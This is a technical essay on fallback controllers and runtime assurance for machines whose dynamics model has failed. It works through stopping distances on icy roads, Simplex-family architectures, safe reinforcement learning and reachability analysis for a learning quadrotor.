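# Safe fallback control after the assumed dynamics model has failed

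## Why a fallback also needs a model

A fallback controller is the controller or manoeuvre that takes over a machine when its operators can no longer rely on the primary one. It may be a braking manoeuvre in a driverless car, a mode that points a satellite's solar panels at the sun, or a simpler set of control laws in an airliner. Engineers mostly add fallbacks because they cannot verify the primary controller, which may be a neural network, a large body of software or a person. Runtime assurance is the practice of monitoring such a controller in operation and overriding it when it threatens safety.

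*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Although the pilot had passed out, the recovery still depended on the aircraft rolling and climbing much as the system's designers had assumed, and it did.

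A machine can stop behaving as its designers assumed, for example when the road is icy, a wing loses part of its surface, or a robot picks up a load heavier than its specification covers. The safety proof for the primary controller then no longer applies, and the fallback takes over. But the argument that the fallback is safe also relies on a model of how the machine responds.

### The form of a guarantee

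A system's state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment (for a car on a straight road, position and speed). A dynamics model describes how the state changes in response to control inputs, which the controller can set, such as brake force, and disturbances, which it cannot, such as a gust of wind. The model is usually an equation, ẋ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control input and w the disturbance.

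Safety enters as a constraint on the state: the car must not touch the wall. Satisfying the constraint now is not enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, to take an example from Hobbs and colleagues, but no available input will prevent the crash. Designers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the system can stay safe for ever. And since no real system follows its equation exactly, they also state an uncertainty set, which contains all the disturbances, parameter values or models that the proof has to cover. The certified set of a controller consists of the states from which that controller provably stays safe under that uncertainty set. The guarantee is then a conditional:

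> If the system follows the model, with every disturbance and parameter inside the uncertainty set, and the state starts in the certified set, then the system never violates the constraint.

Guarantees of this kind also occur in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which actions earn a reward while respecting constraints. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Some methods only penalise unsafe behaviour and guarantee nothing, others bound the probability of a violation, and "provably safe" methods exclude violations both during and after training. Provably safe methods check each proposed action. An action passes only if every state that could follow it satisfies the safety specification and offers at least one action that passes. By induction, a system that starts in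 such a state always has an action available that passes. If the learning program proposes an action that fails, the system can substitute another, such as the output of a failsafe controller.

Krasowski and colleagues tested such methods on a simulated inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, and all the provably safe ones stayed safe. But computing every state that could follow requires a model. Krasowski and colleagues require one that over-approximates both the randomness in the system and the designer's ignorance of it, and they regard the approach as inapplicable where no such model exists. They also assume that the system's behaviour does not change over time. Methods that make weaker, probabilistic claims need a model too. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) starts from known dynamics, and adds that under random disturbances, guaranteeing constraint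 satisfaction with certainty requires a further assumption, such as a bound on the disturbance. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists assumptions about dynamics among the main obstacles to practical use, since explicit equations are rarely available outside controlled settings.

Invalidation is the finding that the assumed model cannot explain the measurements within its stated error bounds. The safety theorem assumes that the system fits the model, and invalidation shows that this system does not. Hobbs and colleagues call the guarantees "invalid" when the real system departs significantly from the model. That is right in practice, though strictly the theorem is still true and just doesn't cover this system. The system may well stay safe, but nobody has proved that it will.

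*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a paper on automatically constructing programs from specifications, points out that if all guarantees still held after an assumption failed, the assumption would have been superfluous. The paper describes a more modest aim, that a small violation of the assumptions should cause only a small violation of the guarantees. This property is desirable, but it needs its own proof, and some physical systems do not have it.

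### A car that planned for a dry road

To stop before hitting a stationary lorry, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must turn its kinetic energy, ½mv², into work against tyre friction, μmgd, where μ is the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the stopping distance. Setting the two equal gives d = v²/(2μg). The car needs about 25.5 m on a good dry road (μ = 0.8), 68 m at μ = 0.3 and 204 m on ice (μ = 0.1). The certified set for "brake as hard as possible" contains every combination of speed and distance to the lorry where the distance is at least v²/(2μg), so its boundary depends on the assumed friction coefficient.

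A planner that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 may reasonably begin to brake 30 m from the lorry, which leaves more than 4 m to spare. Suppose the true value is 0.3. After half a second of full braking, the sensors show a deceleration of 2.9 m/s² instead of the 7.8 m/s² the model implied, which refutes the model. By then the car has covered 9.6 m and is still moving at 18.5 m/s. It needs another 58 m to stop, but the lorry is only about 20 m away.

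Swerving does not help, because tyres turn the car with the same friction they use to brake. Even if the car could use all its grip in the best direction, it would move only about 1.8 m sideways before reaching the lorry. A car of ordinary width directly behind a lorry 2.5 m wide has to move more than 2 m to miss it. If the car keeps braking instead, it hits the lorry at about 15 m/s.

The fallback in this example failed because the state had already left the set from which any controller could have succeeded, even though detection was quick and the fallback itself was sound. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on learned models that predict how an environment will change, makes the general point that runtime assurance is useful only while the system remains controllable. A planner that had assumed μ = 0.1 from the start would have been safe, but it would have had to stay 204 m away from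 every obstacle. In general, weaker assumptions shrink the certified set.

### The regress

One response is to add another fallback behind the failed one. The new fallback also needs a guarantee, with its own uncertainty set and certified set, and measurements may contradict those too.

The regress is easy to find in the technical literature, usually in the list of assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the backup controller can be a black box. At every step, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre and stores the simulated path if it ends in a safe resting set. If the backup controller later fails to produce an acceptable path, the system follows the last one it stored. This has the advantage that nobody has to trust the backup controller, but the design instead relies entirely on the simulation, which uses the dynamics model. If measurements refute that model, they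 also remove the justification for treating the stored path as safe.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves something similar in a more abstract setting. A verifier screens the actions that a learned generator proposes, and the bound on the risk of executing a bad proposal holds whatever the generator does. The theorem assumes that the fallback's safety was settled at design time. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot that has no admissible action left tries a safe stop, then a short reverse manoeuvre, then replanning, then a call for a human operator. The stop is "always available under Assumption 1" because designers verified it offline for every state in the operating envelope. That verification doesn't cover a robot that has just left the envelope. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control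 for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with changing conditions directly, but its theory assumes a feasible fallback action, as noted in its limitations section.

Every proof has to start from some assumptions, so the papers are not wrong to make them. A designer can choose those assumptions, and there are broadly three ways to stop the regress: giving the fallback weaker assumptions, giving it different ones, or checking its assumptions during operation. The cases that follow, from quadrotors and airliners to driverless cars, test each of these approaches.

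The fallback assumes less than the primary controller did, but it still needs a model. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) considers a disturbance of unknown form whose size never exceeds some number ξ. The controller simulates the backup manoeuvre without the disturbance, and the paper bounds how far the real path could drift from the simulated one. The bound comes from a generalisation of the Gronwall–Bellman inequality, which in its textbook form allows a gap of at most (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1) after τ seconds, where L measures how strongly the dynamics can amplify a difference between two states. The controller keeps the system in states from which the simulated path satisfies the constraint with enough margin to cover the gap. With this general bound, the margin grows exponentially with the length of the manoeuvre, so long fallbacks restrict the system more. The method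 also still assumes that the disturbance is no larger than ξ, which can be false.

The fallback can rely on facts that the refuted model did not contain, to avoid a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both the primary controller and its fallback. For example, a crumple zone protects the people in a car without any assumption about friction, although the claim changes from "no collision" to "a collision they survive". The fallback still depends on its own assumptions. *Towards Safe World Models* lists what a separate protective layer for a physical machine would have to establish: trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene, and a response fast enough for the hazard.

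A system can test its fallback's assumptions during operation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes checking whether observations are fresh, the model applies, and a backup is still feasible. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) goes further by having a drone predict new disturbance bounds from its recent flight history and use them to recompute its safe sets.

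Passing such checks proves little. The method in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) can show that a recorded trajectory does not fit a model, but not that the model is correct. The checks can also come too late. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that restrictions must act before recovery becomes infeasible, and that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance bounds. Friction illustrates both problems. According to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026), estimating the available grip from on-board sensors is a long-standing problem. The paper reports a method that does better than common online ones, but it works offline, on data recorded during the drive, which is too late for the car behind the lorry.

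### Which premise failed?

The braking example assumed that the road was slippery, but the car measured only a deceleration of 2.9 m/s² where it expected 7.8 m/s². Worn brakes on a dry road would produce the same reading, and so would a faulty accelerometer in a car that is braking normally.

The right fallback depends on which explanation is correct, because a swerve that works under one can be useless or dangerous under another. If the brakes are weak and the road is dry, the tyres still have their full grip for steering, and by the same rough calculation the car could move more than 4 m sideways and miss the lorry. If the sensor is faulty, the car only has to keep braking to stop in time.

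Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, including beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the examples of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, postulated an unseen planet, and so found Neptune. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity.

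For model invalidation, Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a consistency set as all the combinations of states, sensor noise, parameter errors and operating modes that satisfy the model's equations and bounds and reproduce the recorded inputs and outputs. If the set is empty, the data invalidate the model. But whether it is empty depends on the bounds as well as the equations. Widening the bound on sensor noise far enough makes the set non-empty again, and widening the bounds on the parameters may do the same.

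To learn which fault has occurred, an engineer needs models of particular faults. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no record of length T is compatible with both the normal model and the fault model. The same comparison between two fault models would tell those two faults apart. But someone must write the fault models beforehand, and a system can fail in infinitely many ways. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an ordinary robot task, in which a gripper closes on a cup without securing it. The cause may be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement, and the missed grasp alone does not show which.

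### Sound fallback claims

A sound fallback claim is a safety claim for the fallback that follows from assumptions that are not undermined by the evidence that refuted the first model. Dropping the one assumption that looks wrong is not enough, because a failed prediction does not show which of its premises is false (the Duhem problem). Any premise the fallback shares with that prediction may be the false one, so it needs independent support before the fallback can use it.

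Suppose the lorry is 250 m away and the car takes the same reading. The claim "Braking will stop the car in time, provided that μ is at least 0.1 and the brakes work" has the right form, because the car would stop within 204 m if both conditions held. But the reading alone doesn't support the claim, since failing brakes would explain the reading equally well. If the wheel-speed sensors also show that the wheels are close to locking, the brakes are applying more force than the road can take, which suggests that the road is the problem. The claim is then sound, as long as the wheel sensors are trustworthy and there is separate evidence that μ is at least 0.1.

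Suppose a second car in the same position has no such reasoning behind its fallback, only a certificate computed for μ = 0.8. It also brakes and stops after 68 m, but its fallback just happened to work. Accident statistics would not distinguish the two cars, although only the first car's reasoning gave grounds for expecting this outcome beforehand. A sound claim can also fail, if μ is below 0.1. "Sound" has a weaker meaning here than in logic, where a sound argument must have true premises.

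*Towards Safe World Models* argues that safety reports should not use the same unqualified label for a formal proof about an abstract model, a proof that holds under bounded disturbances and a record of successful hardware trials. A fallback that has merely worked so far has only the last kind of evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the trials included the conditions under which the model failed.

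## The Simplex architecture and what its recovery controller assumes

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to build a fallback with a safety proof. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade the software of a running control system without trusting the new software. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

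A Simplex system consists of an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation. It needs no verification, so it can be a neural network or a new release that still contains bugs. The baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. At every time step the decision module checks the advanced controller's command. If the command could take the machine to a state from which the baseline controller might fail, the baseline controller takes over. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, the baseline controller then stays in control permanently in the traditional design. Some later versions hand control back once the danger has passed.

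The Simplex literature calls the baseline controller's certified set its recoverable region. Phan and colleagues give the example of a ground rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than the rover's stopping distance, as with the car approaching the lorry.

### Computing the recoverable region

The classic construction models the plant, the machine under control, as a linear system, ẋ = Ax + Bu. The matrix A describes how the state x changes by itself, and B describes how the control inputs u act on it. The baseline controller uses linear feedback, u = Kx, so the plant follows ẋ = (A + BK)x. The designer picks K so that the state decays to zero, which represents the desired operating point.

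To prove that it decays, the designer looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the operating point that always falls. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx. Its rate of change is xᵀ[P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP]x. If the expression in brackets equals −Q, where xᵀQx is positive for every non-zero x, then V falls everywhere except at the operating point. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a state that starts inside it cannot leave, because V would have to rise for it to cross the boundary.

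The ellipsoid must also lie within the machine's limits. Each limit on the state takes the form aᵀx ≤ 1 for some known vector a. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, cite a 1999 result by Seto and Sha that the ellipsoid lies inside such a limit exactly when aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1. Limits on the actuators, the parts that carry out commands, fit the same form because u = Kx turns a limit on the input into a limit on the state. Standard software can then search for the matrix P that gives the largest ellipsoid satisfying all these conditions.

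Suppose a plant has a single state x and follows ẋ = x + bu, so any deviation grows on its own, as the lean of a balanced pole does. The actuator accepts commands between −1 and 1, its effectiveness b is 1, and the machine breaks if |x| exceeds 2. With the baseline controller u = −1.25x, the plant follows ẋ = −0.25x, so x decays toward zero. The command stays within its limits as long as x is between −0.8 and 0.8, and that interval is the one-dimensional version of the ellipsoid.

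The safe set, where nothing has broken yet, runs from −2 to 2. But at x = 1.5 even the strongest correcting command leaves ẋ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the deviation keeps growing until the machine breaks. A controller can keep the machine safe only if x starts between −1 and 1, an interval called the largest controlled invariant set. The recoverable region is smaller still, because it includes only the states from which the designer has proved that one particular controller keeps the machine safe.

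The decision module has to act before the state leaves the recoverable region. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller outputs the worst possible command, +1. From x = 0.6, the model predicts that the state will reach 0.77 by the next step, so the module allows the command. From x = 0.7, it predicts 0.88, so the module switches to the baseline controller. The threshold for switching is x = 0.63. Phan and colleagues list three ways to make this check: simulating one step, computing every state the plant could reach within a step, or shrinking the recoverable region by the maximum distance the state could move in one step.

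The construction is much harder for nonlinear plants. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) treats plants that combine continuous motion with discrete mode changes, and finds the recoverable region using functions that resemble Lyapunov functions. Its proofs also start from equations for the plant.

### Where the plant model enters

Simplex protects against faults in the advanced controller's software. Wang and colleagues list mistakes in its specification, design and implementation, none of which change the plant. They point out that the recoverable region computed for the original plant may no longer be valid once physical damage has changed it. The design uses the plant model in at least five places.

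| Part of the design | What the model supplies | What a changed plant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | The proof that V falls under the baseline controller | V rises, and the state drifts out while the baseline controller is in charge |
| One-step prediction | The state to which a command leads | If deviations grow twice as fast, the state that should have reached 0.77 reaches 0.84, outside the region |
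| Delay | How far the state moves before the baseline controller's command takes effect | With 0.1 seconds of delay the dividing line is 0.47, but a plant twice as fast needs 0.37 |
| Actuator authority | How much a command of a given size achieves | If b falls to 0.5, no controller can recover a deviation beyond 0.5 |
| State estimate | Values for variables that no sensor measures directly | If the estimate is 0.6 and the true state 0.7, the module approves a command that leads to 0.88 |

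Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing backup controller designs set no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers see the full state. They add in a footnote that one can usually reconstruct missing parts from past states and actions, but that this is error-prone.

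One change can affect several rows at once, causing a common-mode failure through a shared matrix. Suppose the actuator loses half its effect, so b = 0.5, while x = 0.4. The baseline controller outputs −0.5, which now has an effect of only −0.25, and the deviation grows at 0.15 per second. A full command of −1 would still bring the state back, but the baseline controller does not issue it. After about 0.6 seconds x passes 0.5, and from there no controller can bring it back. The decision module cannot help, since it has already switched to its only alternative.

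Some refutations of the model do less damage. The baseline controller in the example works for any b above 0.8. If measurements rule out b = 1 but show that b is between 0.85 and 0.95, the old ellipsoid is still valid, and so are claims based on it. Feedback tolerates some error in the model, and a designer who has calculated how much can tell which findings would invalidate the ellipsoid.

### Planning for a damaged plant

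Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha designed *L1Simplex* (2013) to handle software faults and physical failures together, and their 2018 architecture, RSimplex, extends the approach to nonlinear failures. Both weaken the fallback's assumptions by modeling the plant as ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t), where f is unknown and can change with each failure. The designer assumes only that f is no larger than L‖x‖ + b̄, where ‖x‖ is the size of the state, and that f changes by at most L times any change in x. The constants L and b̄ are small for the healthy plant and larger for damaged ones.

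RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates f. The equation gives f = ẋ − Ax − Bu, but differentiating a sensor signal amplifies its noise, so the monitor computes a smoothed version of f from x and u alone. Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor's output equals the smoothed f exactly, whatever commands the advanced controller issues. When the output exceeds what the healthy plant's constants allow, the baseline controller takes over. RSimplex runs this invalidation test alongside the ordinary check on the edge of the recoverable region.

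The new baseline controller subtracts the estimate of f from its command. It cannot cancel f completely, because smoothing removes the fast part of f and because some disturbances act where the actuators have no effect. The proof therefore compares the real plant with an ideal one in which f is zero. Let ρ bound the size of the ideal state, let e be the largest gap between the two plants, and let c measure how strongly the uncancelled part of f moves the state. The real state is never larger than ρ + e, so f is never larger than L(ρ + e) + b̄. This gives e ≤ c[L(ρ + e) + b̄], and solving for e gives

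> e ≤ c(Lρ + b̄)/(1 − cL), provided that cL is less than 1.

The designer shrinks the ellipsoid by this margin, and a plant that starts inside the smaller ellipsoid never leaves the original. With c = 0.1 and ρ = b̄ = 1, the margin is 0.22 for L = 1 and 1.2 for L = 5, and at L = 10 there is no bound. If the margin exceeds the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis, no recoverable region is left. A more aggressive controller reduces c but can also flatten the ellipsoid or leave the system closer to instability. RSimplex can also use an L1 adaptive controller, which estimates f by correcting a running prediction of the state. Its bound has an extra term that shrinks as the square root of the adaptation rate increases and is larger if failures can follow each other quickly.

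Wang and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. They introduced a failure that tripled the main terms of f in a model of an aircraft's pitching motion, and repeated the run 5,000 times with different starting states and failure times. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of the runs. It missed a failure that oscillated at 150 Hz, which was too fast for its filter, although the check on the recoverable region would still have detected the state leaving that region. In another run, the advanced controller began to issue random commands after 0.25 seconds. The baseline controller took over at 0.56 seconds and kept the aircraft within its limits through two physical failures, at one and two seconds. The state briefly left the shrunken ellipsoid but not the original one, as the theorem allows.

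The fallback in RSimplex can support a sound claim because a reading that refutes the constants for the healthy plant does not refute the larger constants for damaged plants. But Wang and colleagues take the larger constants as known. If engineers estimated both sets from the same wind-tunnel data, a reading that refutes one set is a reason to doubt the other. An engineer could also run the monitor with the larger constants to detect when they have failed, but RSimplex has no further controller to switch to.

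The theorem also excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it does not cover the actuator that lost half its effect. It assumes that the limits on the state are fixed, but Wang and colleagues expect serious damage to change them. For instance, a cracked wing cannot carry its original load.

### Checking the fallback in operation

Black-Box Simplex drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues introduced it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), partly because there is no direct way to construct a trusted baseline controller when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. Hobbs and colleagues' black-box backup, with its stored path, works on the same principle.

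At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module uses a model to check that the whole sequence keeps the system within its limits for every disturbance in the uncertainty set, including while the system repeats the last command forever afterwards. If the sequence passes, the system executes the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The safety theorem follows by induction. If the system starts with a safe sequence and the decision module is correct, the system always has a safe sequence stored, whatever commands the two controllers propose.

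Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that start on a circle and have to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of each other. In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed crossing paths at the eleventh step. The decision module rejected them, and the stored commands took the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

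Overriding every robot at once can stop a crowd of robots from making progress. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues therefore let the decision module replace commands one robot at a time until the combination passes its safety check. Over 20 runs with 13 robots, this raised the share that reached their targets from zero to 94%. With 16 robots, the share rose from zero to 59%.

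In the other case study, simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle. Their baseline controller consists of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. The 15 aircraft settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

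A margin of half a foot is possible because the decision module and the simulated aircraft use the same equations. At 807 feet per second, an F-16 covers half a foot in less than a thousandth of a second, so a tiny error in the model of a real aircraft would use up the margin. Mehmood and colleagues say that their reachability methods "assume an accurate system model is available". They do not consider this too burdensome, because traditional control theory also needs one.

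A stored sequence is in one respect more fragile than the ellipsoid, because it is a fixed list of commands that does not respond to the measured state. The classic baseline controller uses feedback from that state, which corrects some of the model's errors. Sheikhi and colleagues note that a stored sequence does not compensate for uncertainty, so the set of states the robots might reach expands over time. On an unstable plant like the one above, a small error in the starting state would grow exponentially while the sequence ran.

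Because the checks happen in operation, engineers can change the model without redoing months of offline proof. In the robot study, a check that allowed for disturbances to every robot's position and velocity took about two milliseconds on a laptop. After the model is invalidated, the decision module could test the stored sequence again under a wider uncertainty set. If the sequence passes, the fallback has a new certificate, which is sound if independent evidence supports the wider set. If it fails, the induction no longer has a valid starting point, and the system has to find a new safe sequence from its current state.

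### Extending the recoverable region

Recoverable regions are often smaller than they need to be, because the methods for computing them overestimate where the plant can go, so the baseline controller takes over more often than necessary. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the region while the system runs. In the paper's introductory example, a variable x has to stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller is about to move x to 4, the program computes that the baseline controller is safe from there too and enlarges the region. From 6 the baseline controller would overshoot the limit, so the program searches for a patch, a short list of commands that leads back into the region. It finds one, adds it to the baseline controller, and in this way extends the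 region first to 6 and then to 8.

Maderbacher and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The baseline controller steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, and each extension took less than a second. The first lap needed many extensions and later laps about 40 each. Searching for patches was much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so they recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

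Every extension relies on the same plant model as the initial region, so if measurements refute the model, the whole region is no longer justified, including the extensions. The enlarged region may also leave the system worse off than the initial one would have. A region that is smaller than necessary keeps the plant away from its limits, and this unplanned slack can absorb some modelling error. Extending the region uses up the slack in the states where the advanced controller tends to operate. It would be safer for the system to stop adding states as soon as it detects a contradiction between the model and the measurements, and to return to a region computed for a wider uncertainty set if the state is still inside it.

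The racing car also shows how much a model can leave out. For simplicity, Maderbacher and colleagues let the car change speed instantly, so its stopping distance is zero. A real car needs room to stop, and much more on ice. Because the model doesn't include friction, the switching logic could not use a friction measurement to detect that its recoverable region was wrong.

### Where learning systems get their fallback

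Phan and colleagues adapted Simplex to reinforcement learning by making the advanced controller a neural network that continues to train while the baseline controller is in charge. They used an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to balance, to compare two ways of learning from an unsafe proposal. Networks trained on the baseline controller's replacement actions made an unrecoverable proposal in every one of 1,000 test runs, while those penalized for their own unsafe proposals made none.

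The penalty depends on the switching condition, which depends on the recoverable region. During retraining, the system also simulates where the network's proposal would have led. If the plant has changed, the network learns to stay inside the old region. Overrides then become rarer although the machine is no safer, so an operator who counts overrides would see an apparent improvement.

Many papers don't explain how to build the fallback controller. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones make the "very strong" assumptions that a verified baseline controller and correct switching logic are already available. Safe reinforcement learning papers from 2026 make similar assumptions.

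*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* assumes that the fallback controller was proven safe at design time. Once the dynamics model has been invalidated, this assumption holds only if the proof already covered the changed plant, as the larger constants in RSimplex are meant to ensure, and the state is inside the smaller region that such a proof allows. Checking the learned controller's proposals, however strictly, does not ensure either condition.

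*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a feasible fallback action exists. This is a weaker assumption than having a verified controller, and it can remain true after the plant has changed. In the example with the weakened actuator, a safe command still existed at x = 0.4, but the certified controller did not produce it, and finding it would have required at least a rough estimate of the new b. To use this assumption after its model has been invalidated, a system needs a way to choose the action without relying on that model. It also needs evidence that the state can still be kept safe, which in the example was no longer possible after 0.6 seconds.

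Other designs rely on a stop, such as the "always available" one in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest stopping as a safe sequence for systems that can remain at rest forever. A stop needs less from the model than most manoeuvres do, roughly a lower limit on deceleration and an upper limit on the delay before braking starts. For the stop to work after the model has failed, both limits must still hold for the damaged machine or the icy road, and the system must have kept enough space free beforehand for the longer stopping distance. The place where it comes to rest must also be safe, which is doubtful for a car on a motorway or a level crossing.

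## A learning quadrotor that shrinks its certified set

In RSimplex, the designer fixes the constants for a damaged plant before the machine runs. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a quadrotor that estimates its disturbance bound in flight, tests that bound against new measurements, and moves away from the edge of its certified set when the measurements cast doubt on the bound. The primary controller is a reinforcement learning program that is still learning to fly. Earlier experiments of this kind relied on improvised protection, such as a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty track for a car practising slides, and a net around a quadrotor.

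### The safety value function

The fallback comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the largest set of states that some controller can keep safe against every disturbance in the uncertainty set. It starts from a margin l(x), which is negative exactly when the state violates the constraint. For a quadrotor that must not hit the floor, l can simply be the altitude. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if it starts from x, the controller does as well as possible and the disturbance does as much harm as its bound allows:

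> V(x) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over control inputs, of the smallest value of l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

This is a two-player game between the controller and the disturbance, in which the disturbance can depend on current and past control inputs but not on later ones. The game treats the wind as an opponent because a controller that keeps the quadrotor safe in the worst wind within the bound also keeps it safe in every other wind within it.

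To compute V, a program starts with V = l on a grid of states and extends the time horizon in each round. It updates each state's value to the smaller of its present margin and the value of the next state under the best control and the worst disturbance. The program stops when the values no longer change. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for altitude and vertical speed but a trillion for a system with six state variables, so the method suits small models.

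The states with V ≥ 0 form the certified set, which here is also the largest controlled invariant set. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists the dynamics, actuation limits, constraints and disturbance assumptions that the computation takes as given. Changing any of them can change V.

Suppose that full thrust accelerates a quadrotor upward at 4 m/s² net of gravity, and that the disturbance can push it down with at most d. A vehicle descending at speed v then loses speed at a rate of at least 4 − d, so it sinks at most another v²/(2(4 − d)) before it stops. If it is at height h and d is less than 4,

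> V(h, v) = h − v²/(2(4 − d))

which is the lowest altitude the vehicle will reach in the worst case. At 2 m, descending at 3 m/s, with d = 1, V is 0.5 m.

The learning program may issue any command while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the fallback takes over and issues the command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance, which in this example is full thrust. Milder commands could also keep V from falling, but Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest one because the model may be wrong.

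### Learning the bound and testing it

The model in the experiments has two states, altitude and vertical speed, and predicts an acceleration for each thrust command. The difference between the predicted and the measured acceleration is a measurement of the disturbance at the current state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar disturbances at nearby states, uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance at states the vehicle has not visited. It returns a mean and a standard deviation σ for each state. Fisac and colleagues use the 95% interval at each state as that state's uncertainty set and recompute V.

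*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that most robust methods leave this step to the designer. It too calibrates its uncertainty set from data, for a robot whose dynamics model is learned. In both cases, the set describes the conditions under which the robot collected the data, and those conditions can change.

Recomputing V takes seconds or minutes, which is too slow for a vehicle about to hit the floor, so the quadrotor runs a faster test between updates. It adds the newest measurements to the Gaussian process and computes the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the old interval. This probability starts at 95%. If the new data shift the mean by one σ and leave σ unchanged, it falls to 83%, and if they shift the mean to the edge of the interval, it falls to 50%. When it drops below a threshold chosen by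 the designer, the fallback takes over even though V is still positive.

This local test checks only the current state, so passing it does not mean that the bound holds along the whole path ahead. Fisac and colleagues describe it as a heuristic with a local guarantee that the fallback keeps V from falling at that moment, with at least the computed probability. They also derive a stronger, global test, which depends on a property of the value function.

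### Why one level set is enough

The usual safety proof assumes that the disturbance bound is correct everywhere, or at least everywhere the constraint holds. Fisac and colleagues show that the bound only has to be correct on one level set of V, the set of states where V equals some α ≥ 0.

V is computed so that at every state where V = α, some command keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound. Because the state moves continuously, the vehicle cannot get from V > α to V < α without passing through V = α. So if the bound is correct at every state where V = α, and the fallback acts there, V never falls below α, even if the bound is wrong at other states.

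In the altitude example, suppose the bound d = 1 is correct above 0.3 m but wrong below it, where a strong draught pushes the vehicle down. The level set V = 0 contains states close to the floor, so the original certificate fails. The level set V = 0.5 contains only states at 0.5 m or higher, so a vehicle that applies full thrust whenever V falls to 0.5 never sinks below 0.5 m and never reaches the draught. Its certified set is now smaller, but it did not have to compute a new value function.

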